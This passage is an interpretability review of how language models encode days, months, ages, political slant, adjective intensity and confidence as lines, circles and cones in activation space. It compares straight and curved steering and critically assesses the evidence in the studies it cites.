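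The dimension of greatest variation was usually an "intensity" direction rather than the circles, and it appeared in the plots as the radius of the circle. Engels and colleagues suggest that the shape is best thought of as a cone. The angle gives the day, and the distance from the tip gives the intensity, as Olah's rule of intensity as scaling would predict.

Because GPT-2 is very poor at calendar arithmetic, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were used to test whether models compute with the circles that represent days and months. The prompts took forms such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. A second experiment replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire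 activation.

They also moved Mistral's weekday activations to points throughout the plane of the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. The model's answers indicated that the angle determines the day. This experiment varied angle and distance from the centre separately, unlike the swaps of averages in the line-breaking study, so it is better evidence that the value does not depend on distance.

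Adding "very late" to a weekday moved the activation slightly towards the next day. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the model represents time on a continuous scale, but in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekday circle behaves as seven separate states.

### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of one direction, which moves an activation off a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this with steering along the curve. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?"

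To fit a curve, they first reduced the activations from layer 28 to the 64 dimensions with the most variance. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages in order. They made a second curve from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, taking square roots so that ordinary distances measure how much two sets of probabilities differ.

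The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve, and how far the outputs deviated from this curve during steering (lower is better).

| Answers | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
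| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look because both curves connect the averages in the known order. Even averages at random positions would give a high correlation if each were about equally far from the next. The low correlations for straight lines are more informative. For ages, the direct distance between two activations is evidently a poor guide to the number of years between them.

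Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, and finally Thursday. Steering along straight paths made probability jump between answers that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more probable than any single answer. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the curved path passes through the average activation for every day on the way.

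The reverse experiment is less circular. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a smooth path through the outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight path did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages).

Steering along a straight path can also distort the output without changing its order. In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), one set of activations leads the model to predict numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, and another leads to a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Steering straight from the first to the second passes through a mean of 500, but the distribution there is much too wide.

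Wurgaft and colleagues found the largest mismatch in a small video model, which they trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The activations for the car's positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so positions at opposite ends of the track can have almost the same activation. Distance along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance.

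The 0.99 should be treated with some caution because the researchers calculated these "outputs" from the activations, by measuring how close each activation was to the average for each position. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along the straight path made it blur and then jump to its destination.

A fitted curve also includes points that may not match any natural activation. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) applies the same procedure to ten time spans from one day to 500 years, so the curve between the ten averages is interpolated. The average for each value can also lie close to a line even if the activations for individual tokens do not, as *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes.

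### Lines, helices and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, catalogued the shapes of nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Concept | Texts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in degrees Fahrenheit | 150 | line |
| Age | 99 | line |
| Formality | 1,000 | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | line |
| Political bias | varies | one continuous dimension |
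| Year | 199 | helix |
| Day of the week, with a time of day | 420 | circle |
| Colour, from its hex code | about 900 | paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface |
| Country, from its coordinates | about 4,000 | hierarchical tree |

A "line" in this table is a sequence with two ends. It may bend, so the label doesn't mean that distances along one direction are accurate. Bhalla and colleagues also describe the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku as having a "linear topology". The table lists ages as a line, but in layer 28 of what is nominally the same model, Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight-line distances between ages matched the outputs poorly.

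Some properties have two coordinates, so they need a surface. On the colour surface, hue runs in a circle and lightness is a second dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere, in positions that match those in the night sky.

An SAE represents activations using directions with non-negative coefficients, so it has to build a curve out of directions. If the curve lies within three dimensions, three directions might be enough, all active for every value but in changing proportions. Alternatively, each direction could cover one stretch of the curve and be inactive elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture of the two, which they call "dilution". Many partly redundant features covered overlapping stretches, and rebuilding a curve took far more features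 than it had dimensions.

When the quantity was a calendar year, most of the SAEs had some features that activated on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Identifying a specific year takes a group of these features.

Finding the group of features that covers a curve is difficult because features for neighbouring stretches don't necessarily have similar directions. Grouping features by cosine similarity, the method Engels and colleagues used, failed to separate those for colours, weekdays and temperature. Grouping them by how often they are active together worked better.

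It is also unclear how much the division of a curve depends on the SAE. In the line-breaking study, crosscoders of different sizes divided the character counts into very similar ranges. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features matched poorly between their SAEs, but much better when they compared the SAEs only on activations from a particular curve.

### When a straight direction is good enough

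Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a single direction may be adequate for small changes. On a circle of radius r, a straight step of length t along the tangent ends at a distance of

√(r² + t²) − r ≈ t²/(2r)

from the circle (the approximation holds when t is small compared with r). A step of length 1 misses a circle of radius 10 by 0.05 and a circle of radius 1 by 0.41. Doubling a small step makes the error about four times as large.

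In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere and steered from one group to the other, either in a straight line or with a method that bends the path to fit the data. They defined curvature as 10 divided by the sphere's radius. Below a curvature of 2, the two methods performed about equally well. Above roughly 8, straight steering pushed the points far off the sphere, and stronger steering pushed them farther.

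The results for real concepts were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight direction. But the straight direction raised the same model's rudeness by 86 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26 for the curved method. The straight direction also worked better for humour in both models tested.

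Raval and colleagues tried to measure the curvature behind these differences by comparing the length of the shortest path between two activations with the straight-line distance. The ratios were often far from 1 and varied by concept. However, the team measured the straight-line distance in the compressed space of an autoencoder and the shortest path with a metric carried over from activation space, so even a flat space can give a ratio other than 1 if the autoencoder changes the scale.

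*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for straight directions. If a feature is a single direction with varying intensity, small changes in the feature point along its vector, whereas if it lies on a circle of fixed radius centred on zero, small changes are at right angles to the vector. The paper uses this difference to split activations into a straight part and a curved part without knowing the features in advance.

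They first tried the method on a small network trained to add numbers on circles and to reproduce a list of other values. When they kept only the straight part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the curved part, it could still add but reproduced the list much less accurately. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the content they could interpret was in the straight part, except in artificial tasks with a known curved geometry.

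This is good evidence that curves are not the main format for everything a model stores. But Mackey and colleagues identified the content with a tool that uses a linear map to translate activations into words, which may be biased towards straight features. Their split can also misclassify a curve that varies in intensity. On the weekday cone in GPT-2, an activation can become longer without changing its angle, so the method would assign it to the straight part even though the angle encodes the day.

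## Graded and ordered concepts along a direction

Ages, years and character counts have units, so researchers can check whether equal steps along a line or curve represent equal amounts. Many other concepts come in degrees or ranks but have no natural unit. For example, "scorching" is hotter than "warm", and one senator can be more conservative than another. For such concepts, researchers have to decide whether the gaps between projections are meaningful or only their order.

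### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose "good", "better" and "best" have projections of 2, 4 and 5 onto some direction. The conclusions we can draw from these numbers depend on the type of scale.

| Scale | Familiar example | What 2, 4 and 5 would mean | Changes that preserve the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | places in a race | "best" is above "better", which is above "good" | any stretching that keeps the order |
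| Interval | degrees Celsius | also, the step from "good" to "better" is twice the step from "better" to "best" | a new unit or a new zero |
| Ratio | length in metres | also, "better" is twice as much as "good" | a new unit |

Ratio claims are the hardest to defend, because the zero point of a projection is often arbitrary. If a layer adds the same bias to every activation, the three projections might become 3, 5 and 6. The order and the gaps stay the same, but the ratio of "better" to "good" falls to 1.67.

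Interval claims need evidence about spacing, which a rank correlation can't provide. Ordinary correlation and R² do depend on spacing, but when a concept has no unit, the spacing of the target values is partly a convention. If people rate danger by moving a slider from 0 to 100, the step from 20 to 40 may not mean as much to them as the step from 60 to 80. A high correlation then shows that the projections and the slider positions have similar spacing, but not that equal steps on either scale correspond to equal differences in danger.

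### Scoring words between two opposites

The practice of scoring concepts along a line between two opposites comes from work on static word vectors, which are fixed for each word. To score animals by size, a researcher subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and projects each animal's vector onto the difference:

size(horse) = horse · (large − small).

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested this method on 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. They represented each end of a scale with three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge" at one end of the size scale and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other, and averaged the nine possible differences between their vectors. For each combination, 25 people rated the same items with a slider.

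The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, and it was above 0.5 in 25 of the 52 tests. In the median test, the projections ordered 65 percent of pairs the same way people did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since the average ratings of two halves of the group typically correlated at 0.94.

Results varied widely. The correlation was −0.15 for cities by cost and highest, at 0.94, for first names rated from male to female. However, the result for names is the least informative about degrees, because the list contained 20 common male names, 20 female names and 10 unisex ones. If people's ratings fell at three evenly spaced points, a score that only sorted the names into two groups, with the unisex names split evenly, would already have a correlation of 0.89.

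Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the vectors for just one end, the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" reflects much besides size, and subtracting "small" removes what the two words have in common. The choice of opposites also matters. In *Semantic projection*, an earlier version of the study, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) compared each of the nine lines for a property with the average of the other eight. The mean cosine was 0.53, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. Lines for different properties were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.10), so the lines for one property are related, but "size" in these vectors is a set of loosely aligned directions.

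*Persona Perspectives* (2026) applies the same construction to language models. It builds 33 axes, each from ten pairs of opposite words, to compare how models arrange common English words when they adopt a liberal or a conservative persona.

### Ranking adjectives by strength

An adjective scale such as pretty, beautiful, gorgeous runs from mild to extreme rather than between opposites. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* subtracts BERT's activation for the mildest word on a scale from its activation for the most extreme one. The two activations come from sentences that are identical except for the adjective. Averaging the differences over ten sentences per scale, then over many scales, gives a general direction for intensity. The study ranks adjectives by their cosine with this direction, and the dot product gives very similar results.

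The researchers fitted the direction on one set of scales and tested it on another, leaving out any fitting scale whose mildest or most extreme word also occurred in the test set. The table shows the best average rank correlation with the human orderings for each test set. For comparison, it also shows results from applying the same method to static word vectors. The last column shows the result of ranking the words only by how rare they are.

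| Test set | Scales | BERT | Static word vectors | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 87 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Crowd | 79 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Wilkinson | 21 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The BERT figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each test set. The scales are also short. The Wilkinson scales average about three pairs each, the number of pairs in a three-word scale, and swapping two neighbouring words in a scale that short lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. DeMelo was harder partly because 44 percent of its scales contain ties, which a continuous score almost never produces.

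A single pair of adjectives was often enough to find a direction for intensity. The difference between BERT's vectors for "awesome" and "good" ordered the Crowd scales with a correlation of 0.67, and the difference between "horrible" and "bad" gave a correlation of 0.51. A direction taken from words of praise can thus help to order words for fright or size, which suggests that BERT represents intensity partly in a way that many properties share. *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021) applied the method to other languages by translating one pair, "perfect" and "good".

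Rarity could also explain some of this ordering. In 75 percent of the scales, the mildest word is more common than the most extreme one, so a direction from mild to extreme also points from common words to rare ones. BERT's direction orders the words better than frequency alone does, so it can't encode only rarity. But the study did not hold frequency constant, so it doesn't show how much of the ordering is independent of frequency.

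### Political slant from left to right

Political scientists score the political slant of each member of the US Congress from their votes, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a text. This score, called DW-NOMINATE, runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three 7-billion-parameter models for a statement by each of 552 members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began and trained a ridge probe on each head to predict the member's score.

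The best heads reached rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86 on members left out of the training data, and averaging the predictions of 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes. Without further training, the same probes ordered 400 news outlets by slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had not merely memorised politicians' scores. The correlation was lower for 411 political parties around the world (0.53 in Llama-2), but above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

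These figures are weaker evidence for a graded scale than they look, because American legislators fall into two parties. If the parties were equal in size and every Republican scored to the right of every Democrat, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, a probe would need a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within parties, so it is unclear how well the models distinguish a moderate Democrat from a very liberal one.

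Kim and colleagues also tested the spacing by cubing every score, which keeps the order but changes the gaps, and training new probes. Rank correlations hardly changed, while R² fell from about 0.82 to 0.61 in Llama-2 and by similar amounts in the other two models. The drop could mean that the activations match the original spacing, as an interval scale would require, but a probe that detected only party membership could also produce it, because cubing pulls moderates towards zero and leaves the most extreme members far out. If scores were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 on each side of zero, party alone would give an R² of 0.89 for the original scores and 0.58 for the cubed ones.

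*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 and found similar correlations for Congress (0.83 to 0.88). For 695 members of the European Parliament elected in 1999, the correlations were only 0.42 to 0.67. Probes for the Congresses of the same years did almost as well as those for the recent one, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. Members of the European Parliament probably appear less often in English training text than members of Congress. They also belong to several party groups, so a probe can't do as well by sorting them into two camps.

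When Nourji also replaced the political prompt with a request to spell each American politician's name backwards, the probes still reached 0.68 to 0.77. Much of the information therefore comes with the name itself, whether or not the model is about to express a political view.

Party labels alone leave even the direction uncertain. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party, to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time with a trained probe, but 71.5 percent of the time with the difference of means at the same layer. Tam interprets this gap as evidence that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the trained probe is also a single direction, so a simpler explanation is that other differences between tweets, such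 as topic, add a lot of variation along the difference of means. Either way, two reasonable methods would give the same tweet quite different positions between the parties.

A left–right line can also combine issues that a model represents separately. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that single-axis concepts can cause this confusion and use several political dimensions instead.

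### A line built from neighbouring pairs

A model can also learn an order without ratings or voting records. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) gave 15 arbitrary tokens a hidden order and trained a one-layer transformer to predict which of two tokens came first, using only neighbouring pairs, such as the fourth and fifth. The test used all the more distant pairs, such as the second and eleventh.

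The model learned the training pairs almost immediately and learned to order distant pairs later, as the items' vectors moved close to a line. When accuracy on distant pairs peaked, position along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with rank. The line formed only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and both the line and the accuracy deteriorated with further training.

Weight decay favours a line for a simple reason. Suppose a later part of the model compares items by their projections s onto one fixed direction, and each item must project at least γ further than the one before. Anything at right angles to this direction makes the vectors longer without helping the comparison, so the shortest solution has none. It also leaves no gap wider than necessary. For N items numbered from 0, this gives

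sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2),

so five items would lie at −2γ, −γ, 0, γ and 2γ.

In the trained model, however, the items at the ends were further apart than those in the middle. Singh attributes this to the first and last items having only one neighbour each, but the calculation above includes that fact and still gives equal gaps. A better explanation is that widening the gaps keeps reducing the training loss, even when the answers are already right, and widening a gap at one end incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than widening the middle gap because it moves only one item outward instead of all of them.

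The training data gave only the order of the items, not how far apart they were, yet the model spaced them unevenly, with wider gaps at the ends. A researcher who found this direction without knowing how the model learned it might conclude that the last two items differ more than the middle two. The gaps do relate to the model's confidence, which was higher when two items were further apart in rank, even though its answers were already correct. Psychologists find a similar effect in people and animals, for learned orders as well as for numbers.

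Singh then looked for similar lines in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Digits had a correlation of 0.81 with their order along the second principal component. The first component mostly separated 0 from the other nine digits. Size adjectives ran from words for small things to "enormous" and "gigantic". Months had the weakest correlation, 0.41, as one would expect if they lie on a circle.

The cosines between probe directions for digits, months and sizes were below 0.2 in every layer, which suggests that each domain has its own axis. But with only ten digits and twelve months to estimate directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, two noisy estimates of a shared axis could also look almost perpendicular. A more informative test would be whether a direction from one domain can order the items of another, as the strength direction in BERT did for adjectives.

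### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looks for ordered lines and curves in four kinds of text, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The tasks concern nested brackets, indentation in Python code, rows and columns of tables, and the size of numbers in web text, grouped by powers of ten. For each task, the researchers trained linear probes and then averaged the activations for each value. The last column of the table shows the number of principal components needed to capture 90 percent of the variation among these averages.

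| Property | Values | Probe result on new examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0 to 5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Power of ten | 0 to 8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Probes could read all of these properties to some extent, but the averages formed a clean one-dimensional pattern only for bracket depth and table columns. The averages for number size showed no clear order in the leading components. Other studies did find compressed number lines, but they mostly used short, uniform prompts instead of natural text. Yuchi and colleagues' probes for number size also did much worse on natural text.

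Although it looks clean, the result for brackets fits the presence reading better than a scale of depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are almost the same, so one component can account for nearly all the variation simply by separating "outside any brackets" from "inside brackets". The probe results also support this interpretation, since the probes were right on more than 99 percent of the training examples but on only about half of the new ones.

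The study proposes that clean lines appear when the model can work out a value from the current token alone, and more complicated shapes when it has to combine information from elsewhere in the text. But brackets fit this explanation poorly, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 and depth 9, and the model has to use earlier tokens to tell them apart.

In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads changed the distances between the averages a lot, both for indentation and for number size. The indentation values stayed in order afterwards (rank correlations of at least 0.77), but the number sizes did not (at most 0.23).

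To check that the main components carry the information, the researchers replaced an activation's position along the top three with that of a token with a different value. The accuracy of the probes for brackets, indentation and tables fell by 26 to 83 percentage points, compared with 1 point or less for three random directions. The test doesn't show that the models use these directions to close brackets or indent code.

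### What puts an example in the middle

Most of the directions in this section are defined by two extremes. A score between the extremes may not mean a moderate degree, although researchers interpret it that way. The semantic projection score x · (hot − cold) equals x · hot minus x · cold, so it is zero whenever the two terms are equal, whether both are zero or both are large. A lukewarm bath, a meal of hot soup and cold beer, and a wooden chair could therefore all score near the middle of a temperature scale, but only the bath has a moderate temperature.

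In political text, a middling probe score can come from mixed content or from a lack of evidence. Kim and colleagues applied their probes to essays token by token, and the scores moved to the liberal side in passages about the benefits of immigration and to the conservative side in those about its problems. The average over such an essay might match that of an essay by a committed centrist. Tam notes that many tweets carry no partisan signal, such as Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", and that the probe scores ambiguous tweets near the boundary. Paul is one of the most conservative senators, so a middling score for that tweet reflects a lack of evidence about his politics.

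A control would have to vary degree and cues separately. One set of examples would change only the degree and keep the cues the same, as in "slightly warm", "quite warm" and "very warm". Another would keep the degree the same and change the mixture of hot and cold words around it. If the direction encodes degree, projections should rise across the first set and stay level across the second. None of these studies tested both sets, but several ran similar tests.

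Grand and colleagues checked whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, produced their correlations. They removed the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated items from each of the 32 tests with significant results, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Narrowing the range of ratings lowers any correlation, and with 50 normally distributed ratings, a correlation of 0.61 would be expected to fall to about 0.45. The method therefore orders the middle about as well as the whole scale. However, the check doesn't rule out mixed cues. "Dog" could be in the middle because people write about both big and small dogs.

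The adjective study controls better for context. It puts all the words from a scale into the same sentences, so the surrounding words can't favour one end, and it derives the direction from other scales. Any remaining differences come from what BERT has learned about the words themselves, which may include how rare they are. The control missing from the political studies is a check of the order of politicians within each party. Nourji's backwards-spelling prompt removes political language from the request but leaves the politician's party as a possible cue.

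Singh's experiment with a small transformer rules out mixed cues most clearly. In training, the first item always comes before its partner and the last always comes after. Each of the 13 items in between comes before one neighbour and after the other equally often. A model that only tallied these outcomes would put all 13 at the same point, and the correlation between position along the line and rank across all 15 items would be 0.59. The actual correlation was 0.96, so the model had ordered the middle items by combining the comparisons. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a true order along a direction, although ordinary text gives a model many more cues, which make learning such an order less necessary.

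## Confidence and probability along a direction

A tweet that only says "Happy Festivus" scores near the middle of a partisan direction because it contains no evidence either way. On the confidence reading, every projection similarly tracks how strongly the evidence in a text favours a concept. But projections can look like measures of confidence for a purely statistical reason, even when the model has no uncertainty.

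### From two bell curves to log-odds

Suppose a researcher projects many texts onto a "hot weather" direction. Texts about other weather form a bell curve with a mean of 0, and texts about hot weather form one with a mean of 4. Both curves have a variance of 4, and there are equally many texts of each kind. For a new text with projection x, the odds that it is about hot weather are the height of the second curve at x divided by the height of the first. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

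x²/8 − (x − 4)²/8 = x − 2.

The x² terms cancel because the variances are equal, so the log-odds are a linear function of the projection. A projection of 2 gives log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50 percent, and a projection of 4 gives log-odds of 2, or 88 percent. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The line depends on the collection of texts. If only one text in a hundred is about hot weather, the log-odds fall by 4.6 at every projection, and a projection of 4 gives a 7 percent probability of hot weather instead of 88 percent. If the variances differ, the line becomes a curve that can change direction. With a variance of 1 for other weather and 4 for hot weather, a projection of −5 would favour hot weather by about 5 to 1, because the wider distribution has the higher density that far out.

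These are the odds a researcher would assign from the projection alone. The derivation works whatever the reason projections vary within each group, such as the model's doubt, the temperature in the text, or noise. A doctor can use the same calculation to convert a patient's temperature into odds of infection, but the thermometer still measures temperature. Interpreting the projection as confidence means also assuming that it tracks the model's own probability for the concept.

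When researchers score texts along a direction, they often don't specify whether a higher score means a higher probability that the concept is present or a higher degree of it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) follows the usual practice of saying that inputs further along a direction exhibit the concept more, which could mean either. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* sorts the training examples by the model's own answers. This brings the odds closer to the model's judgement, but they are still the researcher's odds about what the model will answer.

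A classifier trained on a model's activations can give more reliable probabilities than the model does. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained such classifiers to predict whether a model's output was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the best classifiers had an average calibration error of 0.07 across six models, compared with 0.17 for the probabilities the models gave their own outputs. The classifiers learned from graded answers, so their probabilities can't simply be the models' own.

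*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of the network contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Removing parts that contributed only to the score usually lowered it sharply but changed the output in at most a quarter of cases. Removing parts that contributed only to the output changed the output every time and barely affected the score.

### Why training might produce log-odds

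At the final layer, some projections are the model's own log-odds by construction. With λ again for the context's activation and γ for a word's output vector, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" as the next word are

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The projection onto this difference is therefore proportional to the model's confidence in one word over the other. Under the cone definition, the differences for all gender pairs must share one direction.

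Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that next-token training leads to such shared directions. They describe text with a list of hidden yes/no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open, and each complete combination of yes/no values has its own next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

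Their first theorem assumes that the model has learned the same log-odds for gender in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Each difference between paired words, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), then has the same dot product with all of these contexts. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every context can differ only in directions outside the space that the contexts span. Within that space, the differences for all word pairs must therefore point the same way.

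The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't. A context about a nurse, for example, changes the odds of each gender without settling which it is. The assumption also leaves little for distance to encode. Under it, all contexts that leave gender open have the same projection, which corresponds to the overall odds, and contexts that settle gender should have infinite log-odds. The theorem therefore explains why a shared direction exists, but doesn't predict that distance along it tracks degrees of uncertainty.

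Jiang and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't need matching log-odds. Once a context settles gender, one word of each pair has a probability of zero, which the model can only approach by making the dot products larger and larger. For a simplified version of this part of training, they prove that gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, turns the differences for all pairs towards one direction. The proof concerns the angles between these differences, while their lengths keep growing and so depend partly on how long training lasts.

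In Jiang and colleagues' simulations with three to seven randomly linked concepts, the average cosines between differences for the same concept were at least 0.97. They also found that differences between French and Spanish contexts in LLaMA-2-7B aligned better with matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, though the alignment was weaker than in the simulations. These tests compare directions, so they don't show whether distances along them equal log-odds.

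Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) link distance to probability more directly in *Concept Component Analysis*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a final-layer activation is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of all hidden concepts given the text, plus a constant. The output vectors must be varied enough, individual tokens must differ little in the concepts they imply, and the text must leave almost no uncertainty about any concept. This last condition is a problem for reading distance as confidence, because the theorem then applies where there is the least doubt to represent. Log-probabilities can still differ a lot in such cases. If the chance that a text is in French falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its natural logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2.

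If distance encodes log-odds, steering by a fixed amount should shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the probability should follow an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering this way and reports a good fit, with effects that are roughly proportional to steering strength at small strengths and taper off at larger ones. The tapering alone is weak evidence that distance encodes log-odds, because any probability has to level off as it approaches 0 or 1.

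### Doubt between two weekdays

The most direct test is to vary the certainty a text expresses about a concept and measure how the activation moves relative to that concept's direction. Gupta and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B with the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. They wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" for one day and "never" for the other, through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse.

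They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop and located it in the plane of the circle. The activation's angle indicates the day, and its radius is its distance from the centre, scaled so that the circle has radius 1. They call the line from the centre through a day's position a spoke. If positions between two days encode doubt, an uncertain sentence should move the activation around the circle towards the other day. If distance along a spoke encodes confidence, the uncertain sentence should move the activation inward.

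The activations moved inward. At an even split between the two days, their radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller than for fully committed sentences. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19 versus 0.22 of a day). When the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lay along that day's spoke, and these activations moved outward as the stated confidence rose.

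The activations formed two groups, one near each day's spoke. If the model had simply added half a "Monday" vector to half a "Wednesday" vector, the sum would have pointed midway between the two days. Gupta and colleagues analysed the groups separately because averaging them would have created a false intermediate position. The pattern also appeared in five other sets of sentences, with wording such as "perhaps", "nine in ten" and "ninety percent". For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

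This is good evidence that distance along a spoke encodes confidence, but the sentences state the doubt explicitly, so the result may not apply to doubt that the model arrives at by itself. "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" describes a varied timetable more than uncertainty, although the versions with odds and certainty words avoid this problem. Even the fully committed sentences only reached a radius of 0.56, so something besides doubt affects the radius, perhaps the mention of a second day. Gupta and colleagues also didn't move activations inward to see whether the model became less sure of the day, so the model may not use the radius as a measure of confidence.

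### The space between the days

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days mean anything else. They first moved the weekday token's activation at layer 2 around the circle in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, so equal steps had very unequal effects.

To map the whole plane, they measured at each point how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation altered the layer 28 activation. Earlier work had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect. They found seven such regions, one for each day, which extended along the spokes beyond the circle. An activation can therefore move some way along a spoke without leaving that day's region.

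The contrast was strong only for changes along the circle, where sensitivity between the days was 3.7 times as high as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, sensitivity was 12 percent higher between the days than at them in Llama, 30 percent higher in Mistral and 1 percent higher in GPT-2 XL. Weekday names in the output account for much of the pattern, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded them.

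Time of day is the most natural way to specify a point between two days. In sentences that gave a clock time and a weekday, 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Late hours moved the activation towards the next day and early hours towards the previous one, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

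The model did not appear to use these small shifts. On the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same length along a late-versus-early direction off the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

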